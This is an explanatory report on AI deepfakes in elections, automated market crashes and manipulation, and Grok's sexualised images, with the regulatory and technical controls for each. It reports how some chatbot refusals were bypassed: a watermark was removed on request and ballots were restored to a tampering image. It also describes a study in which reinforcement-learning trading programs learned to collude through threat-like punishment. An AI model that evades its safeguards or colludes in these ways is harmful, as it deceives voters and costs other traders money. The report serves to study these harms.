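Ireland's case was the most direct attempt to stop people voting. Shortly before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video imitating a television news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It also claimed the election had been cancelled and urged her supporters not to vote, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Connolly had denounced the video as a fake by 22 October, and she went on to win the election.

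| Election | Release of the fake or start of the problem | Public warning | Vote | Penalty or binding order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | About 28 September 2023 | Within about a day | 30 September 2023 | None known |
| New Hampshire | 21 January 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 23 January 2024 | Fine after 8 months |
| Romania | During the campaign | 28 November 2024 | 24 November 2024 | Annulment 12 days after the vote; EU case open in October 2026 |
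| Ireland | By 22 October 2025 | By 22 October 2025 | 24 October 2025 | None known |

In the three cases with a fake recording, somebody noticed and denied it before the vote. That was easier than with most fraud, because the person imitated in a political fake usually hears about it quickly and knows whether it's real. The cases differed in whether the denial could reach the voters who had heard the recording. In Romania, the problem was a whole campaign, and no single recording revealed it.

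### The American midterms of 2026

AI was common in the US midterm campaign, but most known examples were ads from identifiable campaigns. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought its count was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. No federal rules govern AI in political ads, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

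The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video in which an AI imitation of him read out posts he had written years earlier. The ad was deceptive in an unusual way, since Talarico had written the words but never recorded them. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner, where many voters could miss them.

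Talarico, the target of the ads, won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that the ads had failed to sway voters and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Talarico's win doesn't show how much effect the ads had, because he might have won by more without them, but it does make it hard to argue that campaigns can now use AI to win elections at will.

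Campaign ads are also easier to enforce against than anonymous recordings. They run for weeks, their sponsors are known and have assets, and opponents have time to answer. The midterms are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a realistic, anonymous fake appeared the evening before a close vote.

### Whether the fakes changed any result

The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed a representative sample of Americans made-up scandals about a politician. Almost half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but audio recordings and written headlines about the same scandals fooled people about as often. In a smaller Dutch experiment with 278 participants, Tom Dobber and colleagues found that a deepfake of a politician lowered people's opinion of him but not of his party.

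Moving an opinion in an experiment is much easier than changing a vote. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) cites research that found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's Twitter operation during the 2016 US election. One reason may be that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material. These users probably followed politics closely and had already made up their minds.

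Counts of actual cases in 2024 also gave little cause for alarm. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election uses of AI collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* noted that famous politicians could spread falsehoods without AI, through speeches and interviews. But these counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised, and they give a well-timed recording the same weight as a meme that was soon forgotten.

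Another test is how many votes a fake would have had to move. Biden won the New Hampshire primary by more than 50,000 votes as a write-in candidate. He would still have won easily if each of the 9,581 calls had kept one of his voters at home. In Slovakia, Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes, so the recording would have had to move roughly 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for that lead. That could have happened, but there is no good evidence that it did. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that commentators had overstated the recording's role in Fico's victory.

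Connolly received about 63 percent of first-preference votes, against 29 percent for her main rival. To make her lose, the video would have had to keep more than half of her voters at home. She had been far ahead in the polls before it appeared, and the lie was easy to check because news outlets denied it and polling stations opened as planned with her name on the ballot. Ball reported that Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, said a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's victory neither supports nor refutes that claim.

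The main reason for caution is that some elections are extremely close. In the first round of Romania's cancelled election, 2,740 votes out of more than nine million separated second place, which earned a spot in the run-off, from third. An effect of that size, about 0.03 percent of the vote, is far too small for any of these studies to detect. A fake with almost no average effect could therefore decide such a race, and nobody could prove that it had.

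AI may also improve on the methods that failed in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the Russian operation had limited reach because it depended on human labour, used blunt messages and was slow to revise them. A group of AI agents could run thousands of convincing personas, test different messages and keep the ones that work. The forecast is reasonable, but such a campaign would last weeks or months, giving detectors and investigators more time to respond than a recording released the evening before the vote.

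### Controls made for the deadline

South Korea has one of the strictest rules. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic deepfakes in election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban applies even to a labelled video that contains nothing false, so officials don't have to decide whether voters would be misled. This makes enforcement quicker but also stops a candidate from using a harmless AI version of herself.

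Brazil's electoral court has banned deepfakes in campaigns since 2024. For the 2026 elections, it also banned new AI-made or AI-altered material showing candidates, even if labelled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to stand or, if elected, the seat.

Losing the seat should deter candidates well even though the penalty comes late, because it takes away what they hoped to gain, whereas a campaign can treat a fine as a cost of winning. The threat would not deter a foreign government or an anonymous supporter. Courts would also need strong evidence that the candidate was involved, or opponents could publish a fake and blame it on the candidate it seems to help.

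Someone also has to check compliance with a ban. Brazil's rules forbid chatbots from recommending candidates, but the campaign group Ekō found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI did so before the 2026 elections (OECD, *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, 2026).

India relies on fast removal. In 2024 its election commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government. Removal within three hours is fast enough to matter in the last two days of a campaign, but it leaves the person who posted the material too little time to respond. A government that can order removals may also be running for re-election.

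The UK's Electoral Commission plans to send alerts and leave most decisions to others. Ball describes a system in which AI scans posts, staff check what it flags, and the commission tells the candidate or party affected within three hours of the first post. Rangarajan chose three hours because that is about how long a fake takes to go viral. Finding whoever made it would take weeks or months, if it were possible at all, so the commission doesn't try to do so before sending the alert.

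In a pilot during the local elections of May 2026, the software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff found ten of them "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. Automatically removing every flagged post would have taken down the other 137 too. The figures don't show how many fakes the software missed. Rangarajan said the ten posts had no great effect, so nobody yet knows how well an alert would work against a fast-spreading fake.

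An alert helps only if voters hear the correction from someone they trust. Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters directly about an AI-generated image showing false election results, which had appeared before the polls closed, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Such warnings may now be harder to coordinate in the United States. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government, states and companies had weakened before the midterms.

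### Refusals and marks in the AI tools

AI companies can act even earlier by refusing to make the fake. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested whether they do between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results.

The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about matters such as rigged machines and mass fraud, based on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, although some made small factual mistakes while rebutting them. In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 percent of them and Gemini to 18 percent.

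The Brennan Center then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool it tested produced some. The results included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* found in 2024 that popular image tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but AI tools clearly still produce election disinformation.

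Some refusals were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make the fake memo only with a watermark saying it was fictional and refused to remove the mark, but the faster version removed it on request. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back. By October, OpenAI had closed the loophole in ChatGPT, which was answering such requests with cartoons. Gemini and Meta AI had become more permissive. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

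Refusals make forgery somewhat harder. OpenAI reported rejecting more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Nobody knows how many of those users had bad intentions, or how many simply went to another tool. A determined forger can also download a model and run it where no company can refuse the request.

Companies can also interrupt some operations. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 invented news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. It could do that because ChatGPT runs on its computers. Some of the stories had already appeared in real outlets by then.

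*Provenance marks* record how someone made a file, either in attached data or in a hidden signal inside the image or sound. They could speed up detection, because a platform could check a suspicious file within seconds. California now requires AI companies to attach such data to images their tools generate, and to offer free detection tools. After the law took effect, the Brennan Center again asked chatbots whether fake images were authentic, and the chatbots still failed to spot the fakes. Many voters would use a chatbot to check, though a dedicated detector might do better. A missing mark doesn't prove that a recording is real, because a forger can strip the attached data or use a tool that adds none. A voter who gets a phone call also has no file to inspect.

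### Free speech and wrongful removal

In the United States, the First Amendment rules out many of the bans that other countries use. It protects a good deal of false speech, and it protects political speech especially strongly. A state that restricts such speech because of its content must generally show that the restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

California tried to ban materially deceptive election content starting 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label, and he found that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. He also struck down a second California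 law that required large platforms to remove some deceptive election posts, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users publish.

A similar law in Minnesota survived an early challenge by Kohls and a state legislator, but the appeals court didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. It found that Kohls wasn't entitled to sue and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

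Mendez mainly argued that people can answer false speech with more speech. This is persuasive for a video published four months before a vote, but much weaker for one published on the last evening, when the answer may not reach voters in time. A ban covering only the final 72 hours, as in Brazil, would therefore fit the argument for a deadline better than California's 120 days did, though an American court might still reject it.

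States have more freedom to prohibit lies about the voting process. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such messages could cover a video claiming that an election had been canceled, but not the Slovak recording, which accused a candidate of a crime. Rangarajan makes a similar distinction for the UK. He wants the Electoral Commission to act on fakes that could undermine the running of an election, but not to judge candidates' claims about each other.

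Officials can check a claim about polling day against their own records within minutes, but experts may need days to assess a recording of a private conversation. Politicians also have a motive to call real recordings fake. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two embarrassing recordings of him were fabricated. The news site Rest of World had both analysed by experts, who concluded that one was probably authentic.

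If a platform had removed a genuine recording like that two days before a vote, restoring it the following week would have helped voters no more than correcting a fake too late. The deadline therefore strengthens the case for fast warnings more than for fast removal, because voters can still hear a recording with a mistaken warning and judge for themselves.

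## Market crashes and manipulation that finish in minutes

Finance has dealt with fast automated harm for longer than most fields, so it offers unusually good evidence on what automatic controls and late penalties achieve. A stock exchange can cancel a bad trade the same evening, whereas a court can rarely undo harm to an election. Exchanges can also halt trading automatically, and they keep a record of every order.

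Most of that evidence comes from ordinary software following fixed rules. AI has played a part in several cases since 2023, and authorities in Britain and China announced penalties in three of them in 2026. None of the publicly known AI cases did damage on the scale of the older software cases.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The fast trading programs behind the crash weren't AI in the modern sense.

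MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

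The program sold faster as trading volume rose, even though higher volume didn't mean there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

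At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to come back. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual stocks took longer to recover. Many trading firms had built pauses into their own systems, and when these took effect, the usual buyers withdrew all at once. Some sell orders could then be matched only with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers to buy at prices nobody expected to trade at. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010) describes one stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00 p.m.

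Almost five years later, on 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had been *spoofing*, or placing orders he planned to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-Mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and trying to do so tens of thousands of times up to April 2015. In January 2020, a US judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

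After the crash, it took five years to stop Sarao, who kept breaking the law, and ten years to punish him. However, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full record of orders, including those that never led to a trade, and thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ordinary software, not AI, also caused losses at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the software made share trades that nobody intended, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

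Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When customer orders carrying the signal reached that server, the old function began sending orders to the market. It could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept going. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

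From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. After trading started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there as well.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the firm's trading losses. The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so the threat of a larger or faster one probably wouldn't have made the firm more careful that morning. Knight already had a strong reason to avoid the mistake but didn't know it was making one.

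### False news and AI

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within a few minutes and regained it after the agency and the White House denied the story. Many people blamed trading programs that read headlines, though nobody has established how much of the selling was automatic. Nearly three years later, the Justice Department charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, but it believed both men were in Syria.

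The hackers needed only a trusted account, not AI. Their one-sentence post from the Associated Press account moved prices much more than a realistic, probably AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023 from accounts that few traders had reason to trust. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by about 80 points, or roughly a quarter of a percent, between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. that day and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department denied the explosion only after prices had recovered. No authority is publicly known to have punished anyone over the image.

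The AI cases that led to penalties in 2026 were even smaller. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes Sun Zheyuan, an investor who traded futures in soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. In November 2023 Sun used AI to write 17 articles claiming that a boiler failure had stopped production at a large soda ash company and that an earthquake had damaged its factory. The articles had fewer than 9,000 views in total by the day after each batch appeared. Sun made 85,000 yuan (about $12,000). In August 2026 the regulator disclosed that it had confiscated the profit and fined Sun another 400,000 yuan. Lawyers interviewed for the report thought blaming the AI would be almost no defence.

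Police acted faster in another Chinese case. On 20 May 2026 a man in Sichuan posted an AI-written article of about 3,000 characters with invented claims about share-trading taxes and rules. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) reported just over a month later that police had penalised him. The police concluded that he wanted advertising revenue from readers, so there were no suspicious trades to find.

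In Britain, Christopher Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of shares in the energy company Touchstone Exploration in 2024 and then invented a £154 million takeover bid for it. According to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026), he used ChatGPT for templates and advice on forging documents, including a bank letter stating that his imaginary firm held £217 million. He met Touchstone's chief executive in a London hotel under a false name. The chief executive thought the offer was too good to be true, and the company never announced it. Woolcott was sentenced to two years in prison, suspended for two years, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026).

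| Case | Technology | Harm window | Penalty or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Fixed-rule trading programs | About 20 minutes | Sarao: civil order after 6½ years, sentence after almost 10 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Faulty fixed-rule software | About 45 minutes | Fine after 14 months |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Hacked account | A few minutes | Charges after almost 3 years |
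| Pentagon image, 2023 | Probably an AI image | About 7 minutes | None known |
| Soda ash articles, 2023 | AI-written text | Not known | Fine disclosed after 2 years and 8 months |
| Touchstone bid | ChatGPT helped with forgeries | None, because the bid failed | Sentence in November 2026 |

In the four cases where the duration of the harm is known, no investigator could have intervened in time. Anything that limited the damage had to be in place already or work within minutes.

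### Checks on orders and limits on prices

The earliest controls check an order before it reaches the exchange. Some US brokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no check first. The SEC ended this with Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010. A broker's systems must now automatically reject an order if its price or size looks wrong, if it appears to duplicate another, or if it would take the client or the broker past a preset financial limit. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

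Suppose a broker lets a client send orders of up to 20,000 shares, at prices within 5 percent of the last trade, with a total limit of $10 million. The client's program develops a fault and starts sending fifty orders a second, each to buy 1,000 shares at $40. Every order passes the size and price checks. But each is worth $40,000, so the 250th reaches the $10 million limit after five seconds, and the broker's system blocks any further orders.

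Knight was subject to this rule. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule. The rule had required preventive controls for more than a year, but only the penalty, which came after the harm, showed other brokers that the SEC would check whether their controls worked.

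A second control limits how fast the price of a stock can move. Just after the flash crash, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any large stock that had moved 10 percent in five minutes. These began only after a bad trade had already happened. Since April 2013 a system called *Limit Up-Limit Down* has prevented trades outside a moving band:

price band = reference price × (1 ± p)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most of the trading day, p is 5 percent for large companies' shares that cost more than $3, and 10 percent for most other shares above that price.

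If a large company's reference price, an average of recent trading prices, is $40, its shares can trade only between $38 and $42. If heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $38 and buyers don't take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The band moves once the average has changed by at least 1 percent. If the average drops to $39.40, the new limits are $37.43 and $41.37. Because the band can keep moving down, it slows a fall but doesn't limit the total loss, and a company with very bad news can still lose half its value in a day.

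A third control stops the whole market. All US stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the drop reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the drop reaches 20 percent, trading ends for the day.

In 2010, the first threshold for a market-wide trading halt was a 10 percent fall in the Dow. Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told Congress that the Dow was down 9.16 percent at its lowest, so it did not trigger a halt. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8 percent that afternoon, which would be enough to trigger the first halt under today's rules.

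None of these price limits would have saved Knight. Its orders were spread over 154 stocks, and most of their prices never moved far enough to cause a pause. Unlike price limits, which protect the market from a bad trader, checks on orders can also protect traders from their own mistakes.

### Whether halts calm a market

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best-known success. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited it with bringing back buyers and ending the fall. CME had an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators agreed. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported CFTC staff data showing that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices soon returned to normal. Still, we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also warned that five seconds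 might not be enough after major news.

Halts can also make a fall worse. A trader who expects a halt soon has a reason to sell before it starts, and that selling brings the halt nearer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In a 2024 model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a market-wide halt makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

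On the first trading day of 2016, China introduced rules that halted stock trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the rest of the day if the index fell 7 percent. The index reached both limits that day. Three days later, it fell 5 percent in 12 minutes and reached 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

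Trading halts worked much better in the United States in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. The market hit the 7 percent threshold on four days and never reached 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Its members ran the system they were judging, but the contrast with China is hard to dismiss. The spacing of the thresholds is probably one reason for the difference. After the first American halt, prices could fall another six percentage points before the next one, whereas Chinese traders had only two points left before they would be unable to sell for the rest of the day.

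Pausing stocks individually can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, which traders couldn't value while some of those shares weren't trading. Some funds fell much further than what they held. The firms' private pauses had a similar effect in 2010. A halt seems to work best when it covers everything that traders need to price together.

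### Cancelling trades and recovering money

On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40. More than 20,000 trades qualified. Even this repair, which was about as complete as enforcement can achieve, took hours.

Cancelling trades didn't help everyone. If a stock had stood at $40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but let one at $17 stand. Cancelling also creates new losers. Suppose a trader bought that stock at $10 during the crash and sold it a minute later at $35. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, so the trader now owes shares she doesn't have. Buying them at $40 costs her $5 a share, although she had taken a risk by buying when hardly anyone else would. Trading firms told the regulators that uncertainty about which trades would stand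 had affected their willingness to buy during the crash, so the prospect of cancellations was making the crash worse.

In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer thresholds for canceling erroneous trades, and exchanges publish these in advance. For an event affecting more than 20 stocks, the threshold was a 30 percent price move. When Knight's software failed two years later, only six of the 154 affected stocks had moved that far, so Knight had to bear almost all of its loss, which was fair to the people who had traded with it in good faith.

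Taking profits back is slower, though finance has advantages here too. Someone who manipulates a price has to trade to profit from it, and the trades lead to an account in somebody's name. The FCA caught Woolcott partly through the reports firms must file on share transactions. As far as is known, the people behind the Associated Press tweet left no such trail, because they seem to have wanted attention more than money.

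A regulator that moves quickly can also freeze the money. In July 2012 the Chinese oil company CNOOC announced that it would buy the Canadian oil company Nexen, whose shares jumped. Four days later the SEC announced that a court had frozen the accounts of traders in Hong Kong and Singapore who had bought just before the news. One of them, a Hong Kong company, agreed that October to pay $14.2 million, about twice its profit. The case involved suspected insider trading, not AI, but a freeze would work equally well on profits from a fake video.

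Money may still be recoverable years later if the offender is a solvent firm. In 2019, the trading firm Tower Research Capital settled a case over about two years of spoofing that had ended in 2013. It repaid the $32.6 million that other traders had lost, gave up its $10.5 million profit, and paid a $24.4 million penalty (Zwirb, *CFTC and DOJ Sanction Proprietary Trading Firm for Spoofing*).

Enforcement went worse in Sarao's case. A court ordered him to give up $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that, as Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* reported. By then he had lost most of his earnings to fraudsters, and the US government couldn't get the money back, according to The National. Even full payment would have been only three times the profit at issue, which would deter a risk-neutral trader only if the chance of paying were above one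 in three.

Sarao's prosecution was more useful for detecting later spoofing. He explained to investigators how to recognise spoofing in the record of orders, and the government reprogrammed its detection software accordingly. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that prosecutors had since charged more than a dozen people. The likelihood of getting caught generally deters people more than the size of the penalty, so the case may have protected quite a few people from later spoofing, although it did little for Sarao's own victims.

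### Algorithms that learn to collude

Spoofing is illegal because of what the trader intends, but a trading program that learns by trial and error may do harm that nobody intended. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether such programs would learn to collude.

In a simulated market, two programs have access to an asset's true value and use it to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random or react only to the price, and a *market maker*, a dealer who takes the other side of trades, sets the price. If both programs buy heavily whenever the asset is underpriced, they push the price up and reduce each other's profit. Both would earn more if each bought only a little, but then either could gain by secretly buying more.

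The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each trade the program updates one of them:

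new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiments they were 0.01 and 0.95. If the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 10 and the best estimate for the next situation is 100, the new estimate is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (10 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.05. At first the programs mostly choose orders at random, and over time they increasingly pick the order with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and no one programmed them to cooperate.

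Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, ending each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. They scored profits on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75 and earned about 10 percent more than they would have under full competition. A perfect cartel would therefore have earned only about 13 percent more.

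The two programs colluded through something like a threat. Both traded cautiously until the price moved more than usual, which could mean that the other had bought or sold too much. Then both traded aggressively for about two periods, which hurt profits, before returning to caution. The collusion disappeared when the researchers stopped the programs from observing the last price, which is good evidence that they were using it to monitor each other.

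With a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the programs still earned more than they would have by competing. Large orders sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, and after such a loss a program rarely tried a large order again. Lucky wins distorted its estimates of profit less, because it repeated those orders until the estimates came down. Both programs therefore became too cautious, which benefited both. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". In either case, prices reflected the asset's true value less well, and other traders found it harder to trade without moving the price.

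US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, which investigators look for in messages and meetings. Here there would be no agreement to find. Other traders lose the same money whether or not the behavior is called collusion, but the label is disputed. The columnist Aaron Brown, who thought the word implied a secret agreement, objected to the whole idea in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" He has a point about blame, and some economists wouldn't call the second pattern collusion either.

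A law could judge trading programs by their effects and ignore intent, but cautious trading is legal and usually sensible, since any large investor tries not to move the price. A court would therefore have to decide how aggressively the programs would have traded under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate that because they had built the market and knew what every asset was worth, which nobody knows in a real market.

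The experiment also differs from real trading. It usually involved only two programs, both very simple, and their behavior took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. Adding more programs weakened the collusion. The study shows that collusion without agreement is possible in such a market, but it provides little evidence of how common it is.

If trading programs do learn to collude, the harm will build slowly, unlike in a flash crash. Each trade would cost other investors a little, perhaps for years, so there would be plenty of time to stop the collusion once somebody noticed. Trading halts wouldn't help, because no price would move suddenly. Trading firms often train these programs in simulated markets already, and a regulator could require firms to test for collusion there before using a program with real money. But a program that competes against one set of rivals in a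 test may still learn to cooperate with another.

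## Sexual deepfakes and impersonation fraud

Someone can make a sexual deepfake in seconds, and it can humiliate its victim within minutes of going online. A fraudulent payment can leave a company's account about as quickly. Authorities can rarely stop a single deepfake or fraudulent payment, or justify a large investigation into it. But the same tool or gang often produces many over days or weeks, so shutting it down can still prevent most of the harm.

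### Grok in the new year of 2026

At the start of 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owned the social network X and made Grok, a chatbot with its own account there. On 29 December 2025 X had launched a feature that let users edit other people's photos by typing a request such as "put her in a bikini", according to SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok's account then posted the altered picture publicly, so users didn't have to find somewhere to publish it, as they did with older "nudifier" tools.

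Requests to Grok for images surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

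The campaign group CCDH estimated about three million sexualised images. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error on that total is only about 1 percent. The estimates differ mainly because CCDH also counted men and children, and it treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It didn't say how many people had consented. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

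A third count supports the lower estimate for women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. Of those images, 81 percent showed people who appeared to be women, or about 43 percent of the whole sample.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature |
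| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak; India's government demands a report from X within 72 hours |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 8–9 January | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will stop putting real people in revealing clothes; California's attorney general opens an investigation |
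| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 26 March | A Dutch court orders xAI and X to stop |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 3 December | The Commission has still not reached a decision |

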